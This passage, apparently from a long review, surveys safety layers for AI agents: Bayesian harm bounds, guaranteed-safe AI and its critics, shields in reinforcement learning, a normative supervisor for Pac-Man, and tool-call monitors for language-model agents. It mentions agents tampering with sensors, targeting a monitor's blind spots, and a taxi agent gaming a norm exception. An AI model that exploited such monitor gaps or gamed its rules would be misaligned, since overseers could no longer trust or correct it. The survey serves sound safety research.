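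They accept that tests can support numerical claims. If two obstacle detectors each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But fog might blind both detectors at once, and then the calculation is wrong. As with the million test miles, the figure holds only while conditions stay the same, which becomes less likely the longer a system runs, especially if the system changes its surroundings.

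A proof has the same weakness, since it applies only if the world resembles the model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model's assumptions are at least explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory helps, but weaker evidence for guarantees, because bridge builders use theory to calculate loads and then add a safety margin.

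### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

A probabilistic shield works only if its model has the right probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system can guarantee when it has several candidate models and does not know which is true. Bengio also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal.

The system gives each model a starting weight, called a prior. As data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to the data, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose that three models remain and that they disagree about a proposed action:

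| Model | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 |

The average prediction is the sum of the last column, about 0.033, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action. But if C is the true model, the action is more likely than not to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules. One picks the model with the largest product of weight and harm, here C, and uses its prediction of 0.60. They prove that after enough data the true risk is never higher than this estimate. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and it requires independent observations from an unchanging source. An agent's observations are not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

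The other rule does not require this. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest prediction among the models it keeps. A always stays, B stays if α is at most 0.25/0.95, or about 0.263, and C stays if α is at most 0.05.

The theorem for this rule has a confidence level, 1 − δ. With at least that probability, the true risk never exceeds the estimate at any time, provided that α is less than δ times the true model's prior. If the three models started with equal priors of 1/3, the results are:

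| α | Models kept | Estimated risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | A, B and C | 0.60 | just under 85% at 0.05, higher for smaller α |
| above 0.05, up to 0.263 | A and B | 0.01 | below 85% |
| above 0.263 | A | 0.001 | below 21% |

The proof uses the number 1 divided by the true model's weight, which starts at 3. Some observations lower the true model's weight and so raise this number, but they are rare enough that it does not rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 60 is therefore at most 3/60, or 5%, since a greater chance would push the average above 3. So with at least 95% probability, the true model's weight stays above 1/60, and any α below 1/60 keeps the model on the list. The highest risk predicted by any model on the list is then at least as high as the true risk.

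At 95% confidence, the estimate in the example is therefore 0.60, and the guardrail blocks the action. Two more observations, each twice as likely under A and B as under C, would reduce C's weight to 1.3%. With α at 0.016, the rule would then drop C, and the estimate would fall to 0.01. Because the action is blocked, those observations would have to come from another source.

### What the bound requires

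The theorem assumes that the true model is on the list from the start with a prior above zero. If none of the three models is true, all three predictions may be too low, and the guarantee does not apply. A longer list is more likely to include the true model, but it gives each model a smaller prior, which requires a smaller α. With 1,024 equally likely models, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. A single model that predicts harm can then block an action even if its weight is only one in 20,000.

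Bengio and colleagues used a list of this size in their experiment with a simulated gambling machine, which has ten levers. Each lever has up to ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's payout is the number of its paying features plus random noise. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the run ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous.

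Across 10,000 runs of up to 25 pulls each, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of levers with a true risk of 50%. Even a guardrail that used the true model allowed many runs to end in an explosion when its limit was 10% per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

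The bound can also help prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one model predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, both predict the same data, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the rule will probably keep both. If interfering with the sensor counts as harm under the true model, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the true model.

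Bengio and colleagues list several problems that they have not solved. Exact weights for a realistic set of models take too long to compute, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and its errors could be dangerous. The agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. A complete theory of the agent's surroundings would also be too large to handle, so they hope to derive bounds from partial explanations. Their theorem requires a list of models that includes a correct one, rather than a single model known to be correct. It is easy to imagine such a list for a robot whose engineers are unsure how fast people walk, but nobody has one for an agent with access to the internet.

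### Objections about the world model

Both sides use DNA synthesis as a test case. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that would reject any order for DNA that somebody could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, and biology has no complete set of rules for this. The researchers concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which somebody would have to measure.

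Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing program Hypothesis, discusses a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much narrower guarantee, that a DNA synthesis machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. An operator could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, without any model of the human body. This check would not stop a harmful sequence that is missing from the list, and a customer might still order harmless-looking fragments and join them.

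Defenders of guarantees can also point out that a proof does not require simulating everything. For example, a weight on a spring with stiffness k never gains energy without outside interference, so if its energy is E, it can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres, however long the spring bounces. Engineers can look for such limits in machines they design, but nobody knows of a comparable limit for a crowd or a stock market.

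Proponents of guarantees reply more broadly that a world model must be conservative but need not be exact, as long as a monitor checks whether it fits observations and a backup controller can take over. Operators can also authorise the system for a limited period and verify it again before the next one, so that each proof has to cover less time.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the agent takes ten steps per second, this lower bound is about 96% for an hour and 42% for a day. Somebody has to estimate ε from experience because the proof cannot supply it, so the final figure depends partly on the kind of evidence that the proposal was meant to improve on.

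Hatfield-Dodds makes this point more generally by distinguishing the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. In the warehouse, the property might be that robots do not injure people. The specification does not cover the picker who walks in after the robot. The implementation may contain a bug, or a rounding error that a proof about exact numbers ignores. Reality includes the picker kneeling behind a pallet. A verifier can close the gap between specification and implementation, but not the gap between the property and the specification or the gap between the implementation and reality. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong.

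He also objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This counts against proofs about the network itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues mainly propose checking what the network does. They compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well.

Their last reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to plan one successful attack may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every way of causing harm. A verifier can also use the knowledge inside a dangerous system only if somebody can extract it in a form that people can check.

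### Objections about the specification

A guarantee for a general-purpose agent would probably need a definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. Every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default value that represents what is normal there. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

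Suppose a hospital robot stops to recharge, so a patient gets her medicine late. A late dose has a value of 0.4, and an on-time dose has a value of 0.9. If the default is 0.7, the robot has harmed her. If medicine is usually late at this hospital, the default might be 0.3, and by the same definition the delay harms nobody. Most of the difficulty is therefore in choosing defaults and values for every situation the agent might meet. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that implementing the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

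Ordinary software systems often lack a specification too. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article by the software verification company Galois, argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of operating systems are unusual because they have clear boundaries and their designers and users agree on what they should do. For most systems, a client asked for the specification may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When the verifiers find that the system doesn't match this material, the client often answers that it doesn't matter or that the plan changed six months ago.

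Galois spent several years working on a formal specification of PDF, a document format that has a published standard and that a billion devices can open. Programs that read PDFs try to repair faulty files, because users blame the program when a file won't open, and each program repairs them differently. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. The finished specification neither matched what existing programs do nor settled what they should do. Galois concludes that if proofs became easy to produce, the world would soon have verified compilers, but progress would then stop for lack of specifications.

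A safety layer needs a definition only of what must never happen, not of everything the system should do. Galois itself cites the programming language Rust, whose compiler checks that a program will not make certain memory errors, whatever else the program does. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, where engineers can define a collision even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly.

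This answers the objection for collisions and memory errors, but not for advice. Whether a chatbot's suggestion is harmful may depend on who follows it. An easily measured substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, might track it well until a capable agent finds ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that AI systems will help, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. People would still have to decide which one is right, and they make mistakes when writing and reading formal rules.

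### Computational limits

An agent given rules in plain language must first interpret them. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) examines how hard it is for an AI system to verify its own interpretation. In a simplified version of the problem, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations. For example, "urgent" might mean life-threatening or time-limited, and "consent" might mean written or spoken. The system must determine whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

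Young proves that this problem is NP-complete by translating a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into it. Each true-or-false variable becomes an ambiguous term, and each clause becomes a constraint. A fast method for checking interpretations would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does that. Trying every combination takes about a million attempts for 20 terms and more than 10³⁰ for 100.

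*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) calls this a provably intractable barrier. This claim is too strong because no one has proved that NP-complete problems lack fast solutions, although most mathematicians believe it. The result also concerns the worst case, and existing programs solve many large problems of this type. Most importantly, it applies to an agent that checks its own interpretation of the rules. A separate safety layer with a formal specification avoids the problem because people choose the meanings when they write the specification, so the program does not have to search for them. People may still choose the wrong meanings.

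Young's other theorem is about how much a specification can reduce uncertainty about a concept such as harm. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all cases are harmful, the uncertainty about whether a given case is harmful is 1 bit. Young argues that a specification can never remove all of this uncertainty, because harm is ambiguous and depends on context. But the standard inequality behind the theorem allows a specification to remove all of it, if the specification determines whether each case is harmful. Young rules this out by treating harm as something outside the specification, so the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on that assumption.

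An incomplete specification can also be safe. Suppose one rule classifies 90% of harmful cases and 90% of harmless cases correctly. It removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty but allows a tenth of the harmful cases. A stricter rule that forbids every harmful case and half of the harmless ones removes only 0.31 bits but allows no harm. Young proposes measuring alignment by the share of uncertainty removed, and the stricter rule scores worse on this measure. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications of the stricter kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Their drawback is that the agent loses harmless options, half of them in this example.

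Young proposes limiting what a machine can physically do. A circuit breaker trips at a certain current whatever the software does, and similar devices could limit a robot's speed, force and reach. This removes the need to define harm, but it would not prevent a robot from handing a patient the wrong pills.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body, backed the idea in 2024 with a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does.

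The plan has since changed. Ammann, the programme's director and another co-author of the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal, explains why in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised thesis. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning part and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, presumably because general models were improving quickly enough without specialised training. The programme also judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to making society more resilient instead. The thesis gives no reasons for this second judgement.

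Neither change is a test of whether the idea works. The thesis does not describe any case in which a gatekeeper succeeded or failed at containing a general-purpose agent. A safety measure could work well even if, as forecast, governments do not agree on it in time, and faster progress in AI could make proofs easier to produce as well as more urgently needed.

The programme now promises an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs for people to audit. Its first application is cybersecurity, where an earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained cyberattacks, including attacks on a helicopter with a crew. Later applications might include power grids, supply chains and medical devices. By May 2026, the tools part was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme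 is due to end in late 2027.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He expects learned systems to outperform explicit programs at many tasks and notes that a few lines of code can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that carries them out.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. The programme therefore funds research on how people can review specifications and assumptions, and how the people affected can help set acceptable risks. Another of its open problems arises when a proof passes from one organisation to another. For example, a regulator who receives a valid proof from a manufacturer still needs a reason to believe that the proof describes the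 machine the manufacturer delivered.

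## Experiments in simulated worlds and robot laboratories

Experimenters can avoid having to ask whether a model fits the world by building the world themselves. In a computer game or a small test arena, they know every state, and software can supply the safety layer with data on whether each term in the rule is true. These experiments measure how many violations the layer prevents when it has this information, and how much work the agent still completes. They do not test whether a camera could recognise the same terms in a warehouse, or whether people there would move as the model assumes.

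### Shields with a correct model

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four tasks, each time comparing a learning agent with and without one.

| Task | Rule | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit coloured regions of a grid in order | never crash; never stay on a bomb for more than two steps | penalties during learning | no penalties, usually faster learning |
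| drive a car clockwise round a block | never hit a wall | still crashing when the test ended | no crashes, faster learning |
| play the submarine game Seaquest | surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without a diver | similar score | similar score, no violations |
| run the water tank on little energy | keep the level in range and limit valve wear | finds the best policy | finds it much sooner |

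The shield also speeds up learning because when it rejects an action and substitutes another, the agent can learn about both in one step. If the agent submits a ranked list of three actions, it can learn about up to four. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that submitted such a list and was not penalized for corrections found the best path. In the grid with bombs, an agent with a large penalty but no shield never reached the maximum reward.

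In Seaquest, the experimenters gave the agent only the picture on the screen, but let the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The test therefore does not show whether a program could have recognised a diver in the picture. In the grid worlds, the shield's model was exact. Alshiekh and colleagues plot rewards but do not list violation counts, so the size of the safety gain is hard to compare with later work.

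### Shields with an estimated model

In tests from 2026, a learning agent could still become good at its task without becoming safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small grid world in which the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training. Agents with probabilistic shields, set to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. In another task, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid an opponent that chased it, and its reward stayed low. With a shield designed for the opponent's worst-case behavior, the agent could concentrate on the task.

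The main change since 2017 is that several groups now estimate the environment model from data. They therefore need to compare their agent with one that has no shield and with one whose shield has the true probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes both comparisons, and treats the agent with the true probabilities as a benchmark that a learned shield should not be expected to beat.

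The benefit of a shield also depends on the amount of data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on four benchmarks with agents that learn from existing records. With small datasets, shielded agents did better than unshielded ones on average and much better in the worst 1% of cases. With large datasets, the two tended towards similar rewards. In these benchmarks only unsafe states carry a negative reward, so the reward figures mix safety with success at the task. On randomly generated environments with little data, the shielded agents behaved cautiously and earned rewards just above zero.

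The measured benefit of a shield also depends on the agent. Heck and colleagues tested each of their shields on a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random. A shield presumably helps the timid agent little because that agent already takes few unsafe actions.

Small samples also make safety results less certain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures safety as the share of 15 test episodes that satisfy the rule, averaged over three repetitions of the experiment. An agent that passes all 15 episodes could still have a long-run failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

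### When the supplied model is wrong

More data can correct an estimate, but a model that engineers wrote and verified by hand may omit something. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines learning with the kind of monitor that ModelPlex derives from a proof. While the readings fit the model, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers. When the readings no longer fit, the proof gives no reason to prefer those actions, so the agent may try others. It then sets its task aside and tries to learn how to return to states in which the model holds. Simplex would switch to a fixed fallback here, but engineers may have designed that fallback with the same faulty model.

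The agent has no safety guarantee while it searches for a way back. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer therefore start with several candidate models. The agent takes only actions that are safe in every model its observations have not ruled out. Suppose the car from the following-distance example has two models, one in which it can brake at 4 m/s² and another in which it can brake at only 2 m/s². It must start with the 117-metre gap. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it rules out the second model and can shorten the gap to 56.5 metres. Like Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm, the guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is correct.

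### A theorem prover plays Pac-Man

Shields enforce a single formula. To test norms with exceptions and priorities, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues attached a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to an agent that plays Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets and normally loses if he touches one of the wandering ghosts. After he eats one of two "power pellets", however, the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts.

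The norm mentions eating, but the agent can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. The supervisor connects the two at every step. Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is in column 2, row 5:

1. The supervisor turns the positions and the ghost's condition into logical facts.
2. It adds constitutive rules for these positions. The ghost is one step from row 4, where Pac-Man would arrive by moving north, so moving north counts as eating the ghost.
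3. From the ban on eating ghosts, the prover derives a ban on moving north.
4. The supervisor removes north from the list, and the agent picks whichever remaining action it expects to earn the most points.

The ghost might go elsewhere, but the supervisor assumes that if the ghost could be eaten, it will be. This over-approximation covers one step. In the larger tests described in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), the logical theory rarely had more than 50 rules, and the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average.

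Sometimes every action is forbidden, for example when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. In that case, for each action, the supervisor assumes that the action is obligatory and counts how many rules apply and how many the assumption defeats. It subtracts the second count from the first and recommends the actions with the highest result, and the agent's own policy breaks any tie. The result does not account for how serious each violation is.

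The researchers trained an agent to seek points, including those for ghosts, and had it play 1,000 games under each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| eat no ghosts ("vegan") | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| eat no blue ghosts ("vegetarian") | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
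| vegan, and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| vegan, and avoid whole regions around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly changed the share of games won. Most of the lost points are bonuses for eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a vegan Pac-Man has no permitted action only when it is between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with one at the exit. As in the merchant's game, the supervisor cannot steer the agent away from such traps.

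The last two rows of the table show the drawbacks of avoiding them by banning the power pellets. Pac-Man can win without the pellets, but their cells now act as walls and create new dead ends. The agent's policy also doesn't account for the ban. It may keep ranking a forbidden move first and "stop" second, so that Pac-Man stands still until a ghost catches him. When the ban covers whole regions, some of the food is out of reach and Pac-Man cannot win. These two agents do no harm, but they are of little use, like the warehouse robot parked in its charging bay.

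Even in a game with perfect information, the supervisor's model contained a mistake. In an early run of 100 games, a vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost without breaking any of the supervisor's norms. Pac-Man and the ghost had entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game marks ghosts as scared as soon as Pac-Man reaches the pellet, before resolving the collision, and the supervisor's rules did not include this order of events. The researchers found the case in the supervisor's records and added a norm against entering cells with power pellets when a ghost is near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. Its win rate fell from 94% to 87%, but a drop of that size could be chance, and it did not recur in the tests with 1,000 games.

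### Exceptions and second-best duties in the game

Permissions caused a less expected problem. Neufeld and colleagues tested an "all-or-nothing" rule under which Pac-Man must avoid eating ghosts but, after eating one, may eat any number for the rest of the game. In 1,000 games, the agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. They suggest that the extra points after a first violation affected what the agent learned, leading it into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They conclude that designers should consider withholding rewards that result from a violation.

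They also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, which required Pac-Man to be standing still whenever it ate a ghost. They replayed one recorded situation in which every available action counted as eating a ghost. With the added rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because moving would have broken both norms. The test confirms that the logic works as intended in one case, but does not measure how often the agent complies.

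### Training with the supervisor

An agent that encounters a ban only at the last moment cannot plan around it, like a driver who reaches a private road and has to turn back. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore also used the theorem prover during training. Whenever the agent takes a forbidden action, it receives a penalty, which it records separately from its points.

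Keeping separate scores for violations and points removes the need to tune the size of the penalty. The agent first selects the actions with the fewest expected violations, then uses points to choose among them. Doubling the penalty doubles every violation score, so their order stays the same. Neufeld proves that the set of policies with the fewest violations is the same for any penalty.

The tests used a miniature maze with one ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games:

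| Norms used in training | Supervisor active in the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With training alone, the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, while supervision alone reduced the untrained agent's wins by a third. With both, the agent won the most games and ate only one ghost, again because Pac-Man and the ghost reached the power pellet at the same time.

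These results come from a grid of 15 cells, where the agent can store a separate value for every state. In the full-sized maze, it has to estimate values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The agent that gave strict priority to avoiding violations stayed at its starting position in this maze, where it could not break the norm. A version that weighed the two scores against each other won 91.9% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game.

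The features also affected which norms the agent could learn. When Neufeld permitted it to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, its behaviour hardly changed, because its features did not distinguish the colours. After she added colour to the features, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 0.02 orange ones. The theorem prover had the correct colours throughout, so the failure came from the agent's features.

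### The Pinocchio pipeline

Pac-Man's norms had a single author, but a self-driving taxi might have to satisfy both its owner and the police, who may disagree about exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that gives each such party an "avatar", a list of the arguments it would raise for or against applying a norm.

After each action, a judging program collects the arguments that fit the new situation and works out which ones remain undefeated. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, which defeats the norm. The police argue that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exemption, so the norm applies again and the program records a violation if the car has stopped on the road. As in Neufeld's method, the agent learns separate estimates for reward and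 violations, and prioritizes avoiding violations over earning reward.

Alcaraz tested the agent on a 10-by-10 grid with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, its final policy earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It missed two points because it could not tell exactly when the morning was about to end, which affects when it may pick up a passenger on the road. The tests compare only two versions of the system, one strict and one that tolerates a set amount of violation. They include no agent that ignores the norms, so they cannot show how many violations the judge prevented or how much the norms reduced the reward.

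In one variant of the task, the agent no longer lost points for time spent without a passenger, and the speed limit had an exception for a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening. The agent learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could drive fast. It broke no norm and earned the maximum of 140.5 points. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and, elsewhere in the thesis, proposes ways to reduce it. Grounding was perfect here, and the judge applied the exception correctly. The fault was in the exception itself, which presumably was not meant to reward a taxi for making its customer wait.

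Alcaraz also proposes removing the avatars after training, which would keep each party's arguments private. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident. But with the avatars removed, nothing would check the agent's actions at run time. Neufeld's trained agent, when tested without such a check, still ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven.

### Robots that simulate consequences

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes experiments with small wheeled robots in a laboratory. One robot had to cross an arena containing a danger area that represented a hole, while other robots, standing in for humans, drove towards the danger area. The first robot repeatedly ran an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict where each of its possible next moves would leave it and the others. If the simulation showed a "human" reaching the hole, the robot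 gave priority to a move that would put it in the way, even though this took it off its own route.

With one "human" in danger, the robot reliably intercepted it. With two in danger, the robot often started towards one and then turned to the other. In 33 runs, it saved one of them 16 times and both 3 times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although it could have reached at least one by going straight there.

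The main problem was the robot's way of choosing rather than its predictions. It compared its options from scratch each time it ran the simulator, and no rule favoured the "human" it had already set out to help. Small changes in position could therefore reverse its choice. A rule that made it keep to its first decision would presumably save one "human" more often, but somebody would have to write the rule and decide when the robot may break it.

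The laboratory also made prediction easy. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the "humans" ran simple programs that the researchers had written. The robot never had to recognise a person or a hole, or to predict what somebody would do who might notice the danger and turn round.

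## Experiments on language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by writing text. To cancel a flight, the model writes the name of a cancellation tool and a reservation number. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. A safety layer between the model and the tools can therefore read the agent's exact calls and their results, much as Pac-Man's supervisor read positions from the game. It has less reliable information about the systems behind the tools, such as whether the airline's database is up to date.

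### Tool contracts and the record of calls

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes each tool with a contract, because nobody can list the states of an airline's booking system the way the tank's model lists water levels. A contract has a precondition, which must hold before the tool is called, and a postcondition, which is guaranteed to hold afterwards. For a payment tool, the precondition might be a positive amount and a valid payment method, and the postcondition might be that the tool returns a confirmation number. The contracts and the record of past calls together serve as the environment model. This model is an over-approximation only if each postcondition allows every result the tool can return.

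A contract covers one call at a time, but company policies often concern sequences of calls. He and colleagues therefore write policies as formulas over the record. One of their airline rules is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any part of it:

Every call that cancels a reservation comes after a call to the flown-flight check that returned true for the same reservation.

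Here "true" means the check found that none of the flights had been flown. The first equation prevents the agent from checking one reservation and cancelling another, and the second prevents it from cancelling after finding that the passenger has already flown.

Other formulas trace where a value came from. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. An amount that the model made up breaks this rule even if it is correct.

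### A plan that skips a check

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, has the language model write a plan before it calls any tools. The plan is a short program with branches. In their example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation, which the airline allows within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
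3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation and stop.

The plan never checks for flown flights, though it looks sensible. A verifier finds the mistake without running any of the tools. It follows every path through the plan and lists the cancellations and flown-flight checks on each. On the path that ends in a refusal, both lists are empty, so the rule holds. The other path has one cancellation but lacks the earlier check that the rule requires. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the model, which may try again up to eight times.

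A correct plan runs the check after step 1 and refuses if the result is false. The verifier has to cover both results because the contract allows both, just as the tank's algorithm had to cover every change in level. He and colleagues use Dafny, an existing program for proving software correct, which checks all permitted values together instead of one by one.

The verifier also checks that every call meets its tool's precondition and that the plan cannot get stuck. For example, the plan would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours ago if step 3 had branches only for bookings made less than 24 hours ago and more than 24 hours ago. Plans are not allowed to contain loops.

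Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for common procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A new plan can use a sub-plan as if it were a tool with its own contract. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also has a runtime monitor. The monitor adds each proposed call to the record and tests the formulas before the tool runs. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan. In the mode that He and colleagues tested, the agent may also make harmless calls outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation when the customer asks about it.

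### Checking calls without a plan

Earlier systems check each call but have no plan to fall back on. In AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, each rule has a trigger that activates it, a predicate to test, and an action to take if the predicate is true. The airline rule might activate when the agent tries to call the cancellation tool, test whether the record lacks a successful flown-flight check, and block the call if it does. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by agents that control robots. Evaluating a rule took milliseconds.

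AgentSpec did less well when Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compared it with their own system, Agent-C, on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With three open models, 65% to 86% of the AgentSpec runs on ordinary tasks had no violations. For example, AgentSpec failed to enforce some restrictions on cancelling flights. But Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's format themselves, and another translation might have caught more violations.

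Agent-C has a language for rules about the sequence of tool calls, with operators such as "before" and "after". One rule lets the agent open an order only after it has found the customer's account by email, and only if that customer owns the order. The record of calls may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's data.

Agent-C checks a tool call after the model writes it but before the tool runs. A solver looks for a way to continue from the calls so far, including the proposed one, that satisfies all the rules. If none exists, Agent-C discards the proposed call. With an open model, it can then rewind the text to the start of the call and generate a different one. The companies behind closed models do not expose the word probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. With the open model Qwen3-8B, the safe success rate on the retail tasks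 was 42.1% with rewinding and 36.5% with prompting again.

The table shows conformance followed by safe success, in percent, for some of the models Kamath and colleagues tested. They did not run AgentSpec with the closed models.

| Model and tasks | No safety layer | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5 / 11.3 | 85.8 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 / 25.5 | 84.1 / 37.4 | 100 / 53.3 |
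| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 / 17.3 | 79.3 / 38.7 | 100 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 / 76.5 | – | 100 / 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 / 42.0 | – | 100 / 43.5 |

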